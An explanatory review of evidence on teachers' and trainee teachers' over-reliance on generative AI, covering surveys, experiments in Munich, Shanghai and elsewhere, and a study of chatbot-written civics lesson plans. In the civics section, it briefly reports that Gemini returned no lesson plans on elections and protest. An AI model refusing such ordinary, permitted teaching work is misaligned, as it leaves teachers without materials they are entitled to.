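# Over-reliance on generative AI among pre-service and practising teachers: evidence and remedies

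## What over-reliance means for teachers, and how widely they use AI

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text or images in reply to a written request. Teachers use it mostly for work they do away from pupils, such as planning lessons and writing quizzes. By the spring of 2025 most public-school teachers in the United States had tried it, and by that autumn most teachers in England used it every week. A teacher over-relies on AI when she accepts wrong or unsuitable output that she could and should have corrected. This is a worry for practising teachers, and perhaps more so for pre-service teachers, who are still training to qualify.

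### The work teachers hand over

Fortune (2025) profiled Sepúlveda, a Dallas teacher who used an AI tool to plan a lesson on shapes and angles. The tool built the lesson around a soccer field, with discussion questions and a project in which pupils design their own stadium. Sepúlveda teaches at a dual-language school and uses ChatGPT to translate everything into Spanish.

In *Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), a special-education teacher said she had tried to get AI to write decodable texts, which are passages for beginning readers that stick to the letter patterns they have already learned. She found it was not very good at that yet.

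Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes Michele Naber, a California biology teacher who used to spend more than an hour writing a set of multiple-choice test questions. With AI, it took her five minutes.

Some teachers use AI to help with grading and feedback on pupils' work. One middle-school teacher interviewed by Dangol and colleagues sometimes removes the pupil's name from an assignment and pastes it into an AI tool for help with the mark, but he finds this fiddly enough that he would sometimes rather grade alone. A high-school social studies teacher uses AI to start the written feedback, then edits it and grades the writing personally.

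### Reliance, good and bad

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) follows older research on automation in distinguishing reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is something a person feels. The difference matters in schools because a teacher can distrust ChatGPT and still hand out a worksheet it wrote.

Suppose AI drafts ten quiz questions and two of them are flawed. A teacher who uses all ten over-relies on AI in two cases. A teacher who discards all ten under-relies on it in eight, because under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring good output. Appropriate reliance means keeping the eight good questions and fixing or dropping the other two. Reliance therefore has to be judged case by case, which requires knowing which questions were flawed.

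That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Hossain and Nawmi point out that researchers built these concepts for tasks with checkable answers, where acceptance of advice is either right or wrong, and that open-ended writing offers no such signal. A mark out of ten for a short exercise sits near the checkable end. Test questions are already murkier, because a question can be factually correct and still lack validity, the degree to which a task, test or grade measures what it is meant to measure. (A history question that any careful reader can answer from its own wording measures reading.)

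Over-reliance is harder still to identify in a lesson plan. A plan can be factually correct and still fail a class, for instance because its examples come from a place the pupils have never seen. Culturally responsive teaching, which uses pupils' own languages, histories and experience and represents them accurately, requires more than correct facts. Teachers must use professional judgment, a reasoned decision about what suits these pupils, this subject and this setting, to tell whether a plan suits the class. Researchers can therefore count over-reliance on a wrong mark fairly reliably, but they need experts to say what was wrong with a lesson plan, and experts may disagree.

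Frequent use of AI differs from over-reliance on it. A teacher who uses ChatGPT every day and rewrites half of its output relies on it better than one who uses it twice a year and prints the output unchanged. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports that, among teachers surveyed in England who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% used it for lesson planning. Yet when teachers were asked about their most recent lesson, only 14% had planned it with AI, and 1% had planned it entirely with AI. High use is therefore compatible with teachers planning most lessons without AI.

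Hossain and Nawmi surveyed 382 American undergraduates about essay writing and found that critical evaluation of AI output and dependence on it were separate traits, not two ends of one scale. This suggests that the same person may do some of both. It is plausible that teachers are similar, but this is a guess.

### Why a competent person accepts bad output

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Anchoring is the pull of a first suggested number or answer on a later judgment, whether the suggestion comes from a machine or a colleague. A teacher who sees "5 out of 10" before reading the work tends to give a mark nearer five than she otherwise would. So a teacher who sticks close to an AI's grade is not necessarily deferring to it because it came from an AI. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to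 compare the same suggestion under a human label and an AI label.

Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool. It is often harmless or even helpful, as when a teacher lets software lay out a worksheet, but it may also keep a skill from forming. Hossain and Nawmi cite a randomised experiment in which writers with AI help improved their essays more than the comparison groups did, but showed no advantage in what they learned or could transfer. Offloading a plan may do little harm to a teacher with fifteen years of planning experience, but a trainee has less to fall back on and may be skipping the practice that would have taught her to spot a bad plan.

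Working conditions, most obviously time pressure, push in the same direction. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher near Chicago whom Michigan Public also quotes, does not use AI for maths questions because finding the mistakes takes so much effort that she "might as well just write the question myself". In England, 35% of the teachers who do not use AI believe it will not save time because its output needs checking. If a quiz has twenty questions and each takes two minutes to check properly, checking uses up forty of the fifty-five minutes that AI saved, which gives a tired teacher a reason to check less. Some of the time savings teachers report may therefore come from checking less.

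In pupils' essays, clumsy sentences and shaky facts often occur together, and teachers learn to read the clumsy parts more carefully. AI text removes this warning sign because it states wrong dates as fluently as correct ones. A social studies teacher in the interviews complained of "lots of wrong dates" from ChatGPT, which she could spot because she already knew the correct ones.

Thin subject knowledge is another reason to expect over-reliance. Teachers can only correct errors they recognise, and they often lean on AI where they know least. One high-school media teacher described using ChatGPT to fill gaps when he took on new classes and had to learn quickly. In *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a former Spanish teacher who blogs on Australian education policy as publicanpolicy argues that AI therefore requires more professional knowledge, not less. The blogger accepts that a teacher with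 a sound grasp of curriculum and instruction could probably deliver much better lessons with AI, but doubts that this teacher is typical and wants policy to start from the median one. Like most of the causes discussed here, this is an argument for expecting over-reliance and doesn't measure how much of it there is.

### How many teachers use AI, and for what

About six in ten US teachers use AI, according to the best-documented surveys. Gallup found 60% in spring 2025, and Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found 62% a year later. The newest figure, 59% for the 2025–26 school year, comes from *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026).

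The share of teachers using AI was 34% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025, according to Langreo (2026) in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*. Ten months after that article, Langreo (2026) reported in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that educators' use had held steady over the previous year.

Other surveys give different numbers. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25. Gallup's figure for the same school year was 60%. TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, found 80%, but THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) shows that this includes the 22% who had tried AI once or twice. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial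 Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI in instructional tasks. Much of the variation probably comes from whether surveys ask about any use of AI for work or only about its use in instruction, and some must come from differences in who answers.

| Survey | Where and when | Who answered | Share using AI |
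|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US, March–April 2025 | 2,232 public-school teachers | 60%; 32% at least weekly |
| Wespieser | England, November–December 2025 | about 8,000 to 10,000 teachers | 88% at some time; a majority weekly |
| Ipsos | US, April–May 2026 | 545 teachers | 62% at some time |
| Brenan | US, 2025–26 school year | school educators | 59% |
| publicanpolicy, on a survey by Learning First | New South Wales, published May 2026 | almost 3,400 teachers | about 75%, for curriculum resources |
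| GovTech | US, 2024–25 school year | teachers | 85% |
| THE Journal | worldwide, 2026 | 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff | 80%, including one-time users |

When Ipsos asked teachers how many days in a school week they use AI for planning or paperwork, 44% answered none, 22% one, and only 8% all five. Among teachers who had used AI at all, 63% said it saved them two hours a week or less, and another 14% said it saved them no time. Nearly three-quarters thought it had improved their materials, though most of those chose "a little".

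In the Ipsos poll, 69% of the American users had made study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials with AI, and 52% had planned lessons or units. Only 15% had used it for grading or written feedback. In England, 46% of users reported some use for marking, though Wespieser adds that this use is limited in depth. If the American figure is closer to everyday practice, grading may be one of the tasks teachers hand over least, even though it is where over-reliance is easiest to measure.

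Ash and Senseman found in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that just 18% of American teachers report formal guidance from administrators, so teachers are mostly making these choices alone. All of these surveys sampled people already working in schools, so they give no direct figure for trainees.

### What teachers say and what researchers see

These percentages don't show whether anyone checked the output. To find out, researchers can ask teachers or watch what they do with a particular piece of AI output.

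In spring 2025, Dangol and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers for about an hour each over Zoom. All worked in one large American district, which had encouraged its staff to use MagicSchool AI, a platform built for teachers. They taught at every level from elementary to high school, and 14 had more than a decade of experience. The researchers list how often 17 of the teachers used AI, and 12 of those used it at least a few times a week, so most were regular users.

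Many of the interviewed teachers firmly opposed using AI output without reviewing it. A middle-school teacher said of using a lesson plan that when "you don't go through it, and you just do it – that's not okay", and added that too much reliance would hurt the children. A literacy teacher said she fact-checks "almost a hundred percent" before posting anything. Others called AI output a starting point. Dangol and colleagues interpreted the interviews as showing a tension between relief and displacement, in which teachers welcomed help with routine work but worried about losing the intellectual and personal parts of the job.

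The interviews are good evidence that the norm exists but much weaker evidence that teachers follow it, partly because the participants had good reason to stress how carefully they check. The district's director of educational technology sent out the recruitment email, and the teachers who replied were volunteers with a reputation to protect. Several described a stigma around AI. One said that colleagues assume users are "just plugging in and using no thought", and another feared the reaction of parents. Dangol and colleagues say that the findings are not meant to generalise beyond the district.

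The answers also mix different kinds of statements. "That's not okay" is a rule, and a person can hold a rule and still break it. One teacher said she reviews what AI generates so that it still sounds like her and stays approachable. That is a sensible review of tone, but it could miss a false claim.

Even if all 22 were honest and checked everything, their accounts would miss some errors, because a teacher cannot report an error she failed to notice. She can read a worksheet, miss the mistake, and truthfully say that she reviewed it. More interviews or a better questionnaire would not fix this. Someone other than the teacher has to know what was wrong with the output and then look at whether she changed it.

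Researchers can study over-reliance by planting errors in AI output, as Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did with Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They can also read the logs of AI platforms, which record what teachers requested and how often they went back to ask for changes. But logs don't show what happens afterwards. A teacher who asks once, copies the result into a document and spends half an hour rewriting it looks the same in the log as one who prints it unchanged.

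Experiments can understate or overstate over-reliance. Teachers who know that researchers are watching may check AI output more carefully than they would in their normal work. They may also check it less carefully, because no real pupil is affected. It is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

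## Pre-service teachers in Munich and Shanghai: what they kept from AI and what they could do without it

The big surveys of teachers left out trainees, who seem to use chatbots a lot. In *From Prompts to Practice*, a survey of trainees on school placements, about three-quarters of the 103 who replied had used one for lesson planning. Interviews with four trainees suggest that they turned to AI mostly when they were short of time or had to teach a topic they didn't know well. Only about 13% of the people invited replied, and keen users were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be a good deal lower.

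When trainee teachers plan with AI, its mistakes can reach a class, and the trainees can miss out on practice in planning. Researchers in Munich looked at what trainees did with flawed drafts. Researchers in Shanghai let trainees use the tool once, then took it away and looked at how well they planned without it.

### Physics tasks written with ChatGPT

*Physics task development of prospective physics teachers using ChatGPT* (Küchemann, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 26 trainee physics teachers at Ludwig-Maximilians-University Munich. Their median age was 23, and most had taught for a year or less and had little or no experience of writing test tasks. Half used the version of ChatGPT 3.5 that OpenAI released on 30 January 2023. That model is long obsolete, so the trial is now useful mainly as a record of what beginners did with its often faulty drafts.

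Each trainee had to write four tasks for tenth-graders, one on how velocity relates to acceleration and one on each of Newton's three laws of motion. The ChatGPT group first practised by asking for questions about Goethe's *Faust*, a Hermann Hesse novel and Quidditch. The other half used a digital school textbook and were told to significantly change any task they took from it, so that pupils couldn't answer from memory. Everyone handed in the original tasks with the final versions, which let the researchers see what had changed.

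The trainees in the ChatGPT group handed in 38 of their 51 tasks exactly as ChatGPT had generated them, changed 12 and wrote one without help. Two experienced physics educators then rated all 103 tasks from both groups. They judged nearly every task to be at the right level of difficulty and the great majority to be correct, with no significant difference between the groups. The ChatGPT tasks were less clear, by 0.38 standard deviations, and much less often set in a real-world context, by 1.04. A standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and by convention a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In both groups, only about four tasks in ten gave pupils enough information to solve them.

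The evidence for the clarity gap is weak. Küchemann and colleagues report a p-value of .04, meaning that a gap at least this big would turn up about 4% of the time if the choice of tool made no difference. That figure assumes the 103 tasks are independent, but 26 people wrote about four each, and someone who writes one unclear task tends to write others. The context gap is probably big enough to hold up despite this problem.

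One trainee in the textbook group asked pupils to use Newton's first law to explain why space debris is dangerous for the International Space Station. One in the ChatGPT group asked only how the first law describes a body's motion or rest. Küchemann and colleagues attribute this difference to the trainees' insensitivity to the value of context, since ChatGPT supplied a context when asked. But the tools were assigned at random, and the textbook group included a context even in tasks they made up from scratch, so trainees like these evidently do value context when they start from a blank page. It seems likelier that a finished-looking draft stopped the ChatGPT group from thinking about it. If so, this is the trial's best evidence that AI changed how the trainees worked, and it would be easy to miss because a task without a context contains no error.

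### How a missing number spoils a test question

In one task from the ChatGPT group, a car accelerates from a standstill to 100 km/h. Pupils had to explain the difference between acceleration and velocity, then calculate the car's acceleration in metres per second squared.

The task can't be answered because it gives neither a time nor a distance. Acceleration is the change in velocity, here 100 km/h or about 27.8 m/s, divided by the time it takes. That would be about 2.8 m/s² over ten seconds or 5.6 m/s² over five. A car that reached this speed from rest at a steady rate over 100 metres would accelerate at about 3.9 m/s².

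Suppose a teacher sets this task in a test. A pupil who understands acceleration sees that she needs a time, can't find one, and may well lose marks or waste five minutes rereading the question. A pupil who doesn't understand acceleration may write down 27.8 and move on. A pupil who likes cars may remember that an ordinary one takes about ten seconds to reach 100, and get full marks if the answer key assumes the same. The task lacks validity because the marks reflect confidence or knowledge of cars, and hardly measure physics. The teacher may also conclude from the wrong answers that the class hasn't understood acceleration, and teach it again unnecessarily.

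Every statement in the task is true, so a trainee who checks the physics will find no mistakes. That is how both groups could score so well on correctness while more than half of their tasks were unsolvable. To catch the fault, she has to solve the task as a pupil would, which takes more work.

At least one trainee caught a subtler fault of the same kind. ChatGPT had produced a task in which a car goes from 20 to 60 metres per second in ten seconds. The trainee added the words "assuming that the acceleration is constant", without which the answer of 4 metres per second squared is only an average. The raters counted the result among the high-quality tasks. (Sixty metres per second is 216 km/h, so the context is a racetrack or a very empty motorway.)

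### Why "unchanged" does not prove "unchecked"

The trainees used 38 of the 51 ChatGPT tasks, about three-quarters, without changing them, but this is weak evidence of over-reliance. Some of the 38 were fine and needed no change. A trainee may also have asked ChatGPT for several versions, rejected the bad ones and handed in the best. That is a good way of checking, but a count of edits to the final task misses it. The researchers also told the textbook group to change what they borrowed and gave the ChatGPT group no such instruction. The volunteers were unpaid and no real class was going to sit the tests, so they may have had less reason to revise.

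However, the published figures do give a minimum for how many flawed tasks the trainees left unchanged. If four in ten of the 51 tasks gave enough information, about 31 did not. The trainees edited or wrote only 13 themselves. Even if all 13 were among the flawed ones, about 18 of the 38 unchanged tasks, or nearly half, lacked information.

Whether those 18 are cases of over-reliance depends on whether the trainees could have done better, and the textbook group's results suggest that many could not. Its members wrote 42 of their 52 tasks themselves, without the textbook, and left out necessary information just as often as ChatGPT did. So the trial shows beginners missing a fault in ChatGPT's tasks that they also make in their own. This is bad for pupils, but it is a different problem from deferring to ChatGPT, and one that banning ChatGPT wouldn't fix. Before discussing the tasks, even the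 two expert raters often disagreed about which ones gave enough information. Their agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Editing a task doesn't prove that a trainee checked it properly, either. Another ChatGPT task described a spaceship of 2,000 kg in orbit around a planet that pulls on it with a force of 20,000 newtons, and asked for its acceleration, its velocity, and the size of its path if the speed changed. The acceleration is 10 metres per second squared, but the velocity can't be calculated because the task left out the radius of the orbit. The ship would travel at 8 km per second at a radius of 6,400 km, and twice as fast at four times that radius. The task was counted among the 12 adapted ones because the trainee rewrote the question about the path so that pupils only had to describe it, but the velocity question was left unchanged.

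Some trainees in the textbook group changed tasks in ways that made them unsolvable. In one textbook problem, Selma, who weighs 60 kg, jumps onto a stationary 12 kg sled, and both slide on at 2.5 metres per second. Pupils can work out that she landed at 3 metres per second. A trainee changed the problem so that the sled was already moving and asked for the final speed, but forgot to give Selma's speed. Küchemann and colleagues found three textbook tasks that trainees had broken in this way, and suggest that asking a language model to solve a task before giving it to pupils might catch such mistakes.

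On a scale from 1 to 5, the trainees rated ChatGPT 4.1 for ease of use but only 2.76 for the quality of its output, and they were neutral about whether it had made them more productive. Yet they used three-quarters of its output unchanged, so a questionnaire about trust would have made them look more careful than they were in the tasks.

Küchemann and colleagues also tested the trainees on basic mechanics, where the ChatGPT group averaged 62% and the textbook group 69%. The tasks the trainees wrote were correct more often than their test answers, so the researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have made up for gaps in the trainees' knowledge. That may be so, but the textbook group's tasks were also correct more often than its test answers, and it wrote most of them without help. People probably write tasks about the parts of physics they understand.

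### What has changed since ChatGPT 3.5

A current model would be much less likely to leave out the time in the car problem. We still don't know how trainees would behave with it, because they have less reason to look for errors when errors are rarer. A direct repeat of the Munich trial with a recent model would help, as the nearest newer evidence comes from somewhat different tasks.

In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 practising teachers reviewed 1,349 feedback messages drafted by AI and left 77.8% of them unchanged. This is close to Munich's 75%, but probably by coincidence, because the work and the people were so different. The larger sample also shows how much teachers differ. Half of them edited fewer than 6% of their messages, while the top tenth revised around two-thirds. A few teachers handled far more messages than the rest,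 so the overall figure may largely reflect their habits. Here too, teachers may have left a message unedited because it was already good.

In *Generative AI's Impact on Pre-service Teachers' Instructional Design*, a conference poster from April 2026, fifty graduate students in physics education did teaching tasks with and without generative AI. Their designs were better with it, particularly in context, where the Munich study found the reverse, and in how they organised the content. The students also reported more mental effort when they used AI, although cognitive offloading would be expected to reduce it. This may be because directing the tool and judging its answers took extra work. Badly structured tasks remained a problem, which the abstract attributes partly to false AI output and partly to difficulties with writing prompts.

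The weakness in context also appeared in a small experiment in the Philippines. In *Analyzing the effect of ChatGPT on lesson plan development*, Edraga (2026) randomly split 16 trainee teachers of Filipino into two groups of eight and gave both the same topic, objectives and time. Three experts scored the plans out of five without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with ChatGPT scored higher on organisation (4.6 against 4.2) and depth of content (4.7 against 4.3), but lower on creativity (4.1 against 4.5). The two groups tied on fit with the curriculum.

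Edraga prints two sample plans for a seventh-grade lesson on adjectives that clearly show the difference. The AI plan opens with a picture of a park, goes through a worksheet, and has pupils write three sentences about their homes. The trainee's own plan opens with a picture of the market in the pupils' neighbourhood. Groups then describe the school, the market, the plaza and the sea, and each pupil writes a paragraph about a favourite place in Calbayog, where the university is. A busy supervisor might well prefer the AI plan, which is tidy and covers everything. The scores are weak evidence because there were only eight people in each group.

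Nicchia's *Designing instructional activities with generative artificial intelligence* compared plans by trainee primary teachers working without digital tools, plans by AI alone, and plans by trainees using AI as they liked. AI was strong on content but weaker on inclusion and feedback, which again depend on knowing the pupils.

### Planning without the tool in Shanghai

None of this shows what happens to the trainee. Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2025) set out to test that directly in *Effects of Gen AI in Enhancing Pre-service Teachers' Instructional Design Competency*, with 30 chemistry-education students aged 19 to 21 at a university in Shanghai. Each student planned three inquiry lessons, a week apart, on detecting iron in food, measuring the pH of rainwater, and energy sources for cars.

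The students had no AI in the first and third weeks. In the second week, after a short introduction to generative AI for everyone, 15 randomly chosen students planned with Eduaide.AI, a lesson-design tool, and the other 15 planned without it. All the students filled in a template with five stages (engage, explore, explain, elaborate, evaluate), and experts scored the plans on a scale built around the same stages. The students also scored themselves.

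In the table, d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations. The last column gives a recalculated d, the value that would produce the reported p-value with 15 people in each group.

| Plan | Scored by | AI group | Comparison group | Reported p | Reported d | d that fits the p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2, AI group using the tool | experts | 76.41 | 63.28 | .008 | 1.77 | 1.04 |
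| Week 2, AI group using the tool | the students | 67.87 | 56.40 | .007 | 2.36 | 1.06 |
| Week 3, nobody using it | experts | 74.63 | 66.26 | .008 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Week 3, nobody using it | the students | 64.00 | 55.47 | .016 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The students who had used AI once were still ahead a week later, when they worked without it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of real, lasting competency. If they are right, at least light use of AI makes trainees better at working without it, contrary to the common worry.

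### How far to believe the Shanghai result

The second-week effect size and p-value are inconsistent. With two groups of 15, the test statistic t equals d multiplied by the square root of 15/2, which is about 2.74. The reported d of 1.77 therefore gives a t of 4.85 and a p-value below .0001, whereas the reported p of .008 corresponds to a t of about 2.85 and a d of about 1.04. The mismatch is even bigger for the students' self-ratings. Zhang and colleagues may have divided by the standard deviation of one group alone, which would give a different d, but they don't say so, and they report no standard deviations to check this against. The effect while students were using the tool is somewhere between large and very large.

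The claim about skill rests on the third-week figures, which are consistent with each other but very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the eight-point lead runs from roughly 2 points to 14, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial benefit to a transformative one.

A bigger worry is that the groups may not have been equal at the start. Zhang and colleagues say they were, because the groups' first-week plans did not differ significantly (t = 1.60, p = .12). But in a study this small, a non-significant difference can still be large. A t of 1.60 corresponds to a gap of about 0.58 standard deviations, and with 15 people in each group, a real gap of that size would reach significance only about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't print the first-week averages, so it isn't certain which group was ahead. If it was the AI group, and if scores were about as spread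 out in the first week as in the third, its head start was between four and five points, more than half of the eight-point lead that they attribute to AI. They could have allowed for this by comparing how much each student improved instead of the final scores.

Another hint that the groups differed comes from a questionnaire about confidence in teaching with AI, which the students filled in after the introduction but before anyone had used the tool. The AI group already scored almost 13 points higher on the 25 questions, a significant difference that practice with AI can't explain. Perhaps the students knew by then who would get the tool and those students were pleased about it, or perhaps the draw had put more confident people in that group.

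The students saw one polished plan take shape in the five-stage template. A week later they filled in the same template, and experts scored the same five stages. They may mainly have remembered what a good "elaborate" section looks like. That is real learning, and teacher educators hand out model plans for this reason, but it is narrower than being able to plan, which includes noticing that an experiment won't fit into forty minutes or that a class lacks the chemistry to follow it.

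One week is also a short time, and the gap shrank from 13 points to 8 during that week. The new topic may explain some of the change. Nobody tracked what the students did between sessions, so some in either group may have practised with AI at home.

The experiment is decent evidence that a single session with AI didn't damage these students' planning, and weaker evidence that the session improved it. One afternoon of offloading is unlikely to make anyone lose a skill, so the experiment provides little evidence about what most teacher educators fear, which is a trainee letting AI write every plan for two years.

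### What trainees do while AI is helping

Trainees' skill presumably depends on what they do while using the tool. In *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Collaborative Lesson Planning*, Sun and Huang (2025) observed 27 trainees planning lessons in groups with generative AI in a graduate course on educational technology. They sorted the trainees' contributions by the kind of thinking involved and mapped which kinds occurred together. AI helped most at the start, when it prompted much analysing and creating, and less in later rounds of revision. The trainees mostly used it to get direct information for practical tasks, and seldom to stimulate deeper thought.

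This could be reassuring, since trainees who take ideas from AI early on and then revise among themselves get the practice that matters most. It could also mean that they stopped using AI at the stage where it might have shown them what was wrong with their plan. All 27 had AI, so we can't tell how the groups would have revised without it. They could also argue with each other about their plans, which a trainee working alone can't do.

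*Design and Development of a Co-instructional Designer Bot Using GPT-4* (Krushinskaia, Elen and Raes, 2024) describes a chatbot that led trainees at KU Leuven in Belgium through a well-known lesson-design method, one step at a time. At each step it asked questions, made a suggestion and asked for the trainee's feedback before going on. Twenty-seven trainees used it to design a two-hour lesson for secondary pupils. They rated it about 4.6 out of 6 for ease of use, value and their intention to keep using it.

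Their written comments are more revealing than the ratings. One admitted to trusting the bot "very quickly" without questioning its answers, and said "my own input is minimal". Another complained that there were so many steps that either the bot ended up doing all the work or the process took too long. The steps were there to keep the trainee involved, but for this trainee their tedium was a reason to disengage. A third, who evidently knew something about experimental poetry, wrote that the bot clearly knew too little about it, and that pupils would have missed the creative side of typography if the class had followed its plan.

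People rarely invent admissions that make them look lazy, so these comments are stronger evidence than the American teachers' assurances in interviews that they checked carefully. But the comments come from only a few individuals, so we can't tell how many of the 27 behaved this way. Krushinskaia and colleagues also didn't test what the trainees could do afterwards. Zhang and colleagues criticise another 2024 experiment by Krushinskaia's group for the same omission. In that experiment, trainees' performance differed between the groups using AI.

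Trainees left to themselves don't seem to go back and forth with AI very much. In *Scaffolding AI-Integrated lesson planning*, a conference paper from April 2026, 137 trainees sent 203 prompts over a set of course activities, or about one and a half each. That leaves little room to question an answer, reject it and ask for a better one. The low number also makes it a little less likely that the Munich trainees were quietly discarding bad drafts, though they took a different course and used a different model.

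### Whether AI builds the skill or replaces it

The clearest recent evidence on what people retain when they no longer have AI comes from undergraduates who weren't training to teach. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had them study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without, then tested them without AI immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though their lead was smaller after a week. The lead lasted among those who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

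If that carries over to trainees, the optimists and the pessimists could both be right. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up, so what they learned probably came from the time that AI freed. A trainee who lets AI draft a plan and spends the spare hour reading about common misconceptions in chemistry may benefit overall, while one who spends it on something else gets a plan without any practice in planning. However, Contractor and Reyes seem to have randomised access to AI and let students choose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may have been the keener students. The result also may not apply to planning, because people tend to learn that skill by doing it, whereas these students were learning about an essay topic.

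The delay before testing may also matter. Barcaui, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group did worse, while two results after one week went the other way. The experiments differ in too many ways for the delay to be the only explanation, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the Shanghai lead as permanent.

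In an experiment in Iran, teachers used AI for longer before having to work without it. In *AI-Assisted Lesson Planning and Teacher Development*, Torki, Rahimi Esfahani and Kiyoumarsi (2025) had 42 practising English teachers write a lesson plan each week for four weeks. Half of the teachers used ChatGPT. Everyone then wrote a final plan without it. The ChatGPT group's scores for plan quality rose from 13.05 to 16.48, while the other group's rose from 12.90 to 13.85. The ChatGPT group's scores for critical thinking and creativity rose by similar amounts. The final gap in quality was about 1.08 standard deviations, almost the same as the Shanghai lead. Here the two groups had similar starting scores, so a head start can't explain the gap.

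The ChatGPT group also received coaching. Every week a facilitator showed them how to write prompts, guided them through revising the output, and had them justify their decisions and judge how reliable the output was. The other group planned as usual, with textbooks and syllabuses. Four weeks of having to justify their choices would probably improve anyone's planning, with or without a chatbot. Torki and colleagues have shown that AI with coaching works better than having neither, but a fair test of AI would have coached both groups. Still, four weeks of regular use under this supervision left these teachers better at planning alone, which counts against the idea that AI must erode the skill. They were also qualified teachers with two to fifteen years of experience, so they already had a skill to build on.

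Trainees in Indonesia did much worse. Budiarta and Kusuma (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Significant Effect*, compared seven trainee English teachers who planned with ChatGPT during their teaching practice with ten who planned without it. The ChatGPT plans scored lower overall, and far lower on assessment (10.3 against 18.4). They also scored significantly lower on learning objectives and teaching procedure, and about the same on methods and materials. Before they got ChatGPT, the seven had written slightly better plans on average than the ten, though the difference was not significant.

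The scores are weak evidence. Budiarta and Kusuma didn't assign people at random, and three of the original ten in the ChatGPT group dropped out. All ten trainees in the comparison group got the same score for objectives and the same score for methods, which suggests the scoring guide was rather coarse. The interviews are more useful. Three of the seven remaining ChatGPT trainees said their later plans were weaker because they hadn't understood how to review what ChatGPT gave them, two said they had been overconfident in it, and one said they had run out of time.

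If the main obstacle is that trainees don't know how to review a plan, telling them to check AI output will achieve little until somebody teaches them what to check for. Courses have begun to do this, including the one in *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), where trainee physics teachers judged a ChatGPT answer against criteria such as correctness and precision. Alternatively, trainees could write the plan and have AI review it. In *From Time-Saving to Skill-Building*, Vernholz, Sims and Treagust (2026) describe a "Lesson Planning Coach" they designed for trainees in Western Australia, which comments on plans the trainees have written rather than supplying finished ones. Trainees would then at least practise planning, provided they don't get the plan from another chatbot first. Vernholz and colleagues have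 yet to test whether the coach improves trainees' planning.

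## An analysis of 310 AI-generated civics lesson plans

Teaching trainees to review AI lesson plans requires knowing the plans' usual flaws. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in 310 plans that chatbots had written for one school course. They examined how much thinking each activity required and whose history it included, rather than checking for factual mistakes.

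### How the researchers made and coded the plans

Massachusetts sets 53 standards for eighth-grade civics, on topics from Shays' Rebellion to the role of political protest. In August 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans on each standard. They used two prompts per standard, one that read "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the standard's name and one that asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. This should have produced 318 plans, but Gemini returned none for some topics, including elections and protest, in a year when Google was restricting Gemini's answers about elections.

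The researchers used short prompts because teachers seem to write short ones. They had first asked ten local history teachers what they would type. Most wrote a one-sentence request, and only two said they would follow up by asking for changes. Ten teachers is a tiny sample, but the trainees also seem to have followed up little, sending about one and a half prompts each over a set of course activities.

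The plans contained 2,230 activities, about seven per plan, such as warm-up discussions, slide presentations and homework tasks. The researchers first placed each activity on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale many teachers use to rank thinking from remembering up to creating. Its top three levels count as higher-order thinking.

| Level | Example from the plans | In class | Homework or extension | Share of all activities |
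|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say what you already know about US elections | 1,002 | 8 | 45% |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 378 | 84 | 21% |
| Apply | Act out a mock protest in a role the teacher assigns | 412 | 133 | 24% |
| Analyse | Examine how political cartoons portray civic, political and private life | 72 | 13 | 4% |
| Evaluate | Use primary sources to judge how far Native Americans influenced US government | 30 | 1 | 1% |
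| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional protections | 38 | 60 | 4% |

When a section of a plan listed several options, the researchers counted only the most demanding one, which favours the chatbots. They also ignored the chatbots' own labels, because many activities labelled "analyze" only required pupils to explain something.

The second scale comes from the education scholar James Banks and measures how far teaching includes people whom history courses have tended to leave out. At the lowest level, "contributions", a lesson mentions a hero or a holiday. An "additive" lesson includes more of a group's history but keeps the usual story. In a "transformation" lesson, pupils study events as the people involved experienced them, and at the "social action" level they act on a present-day problem.

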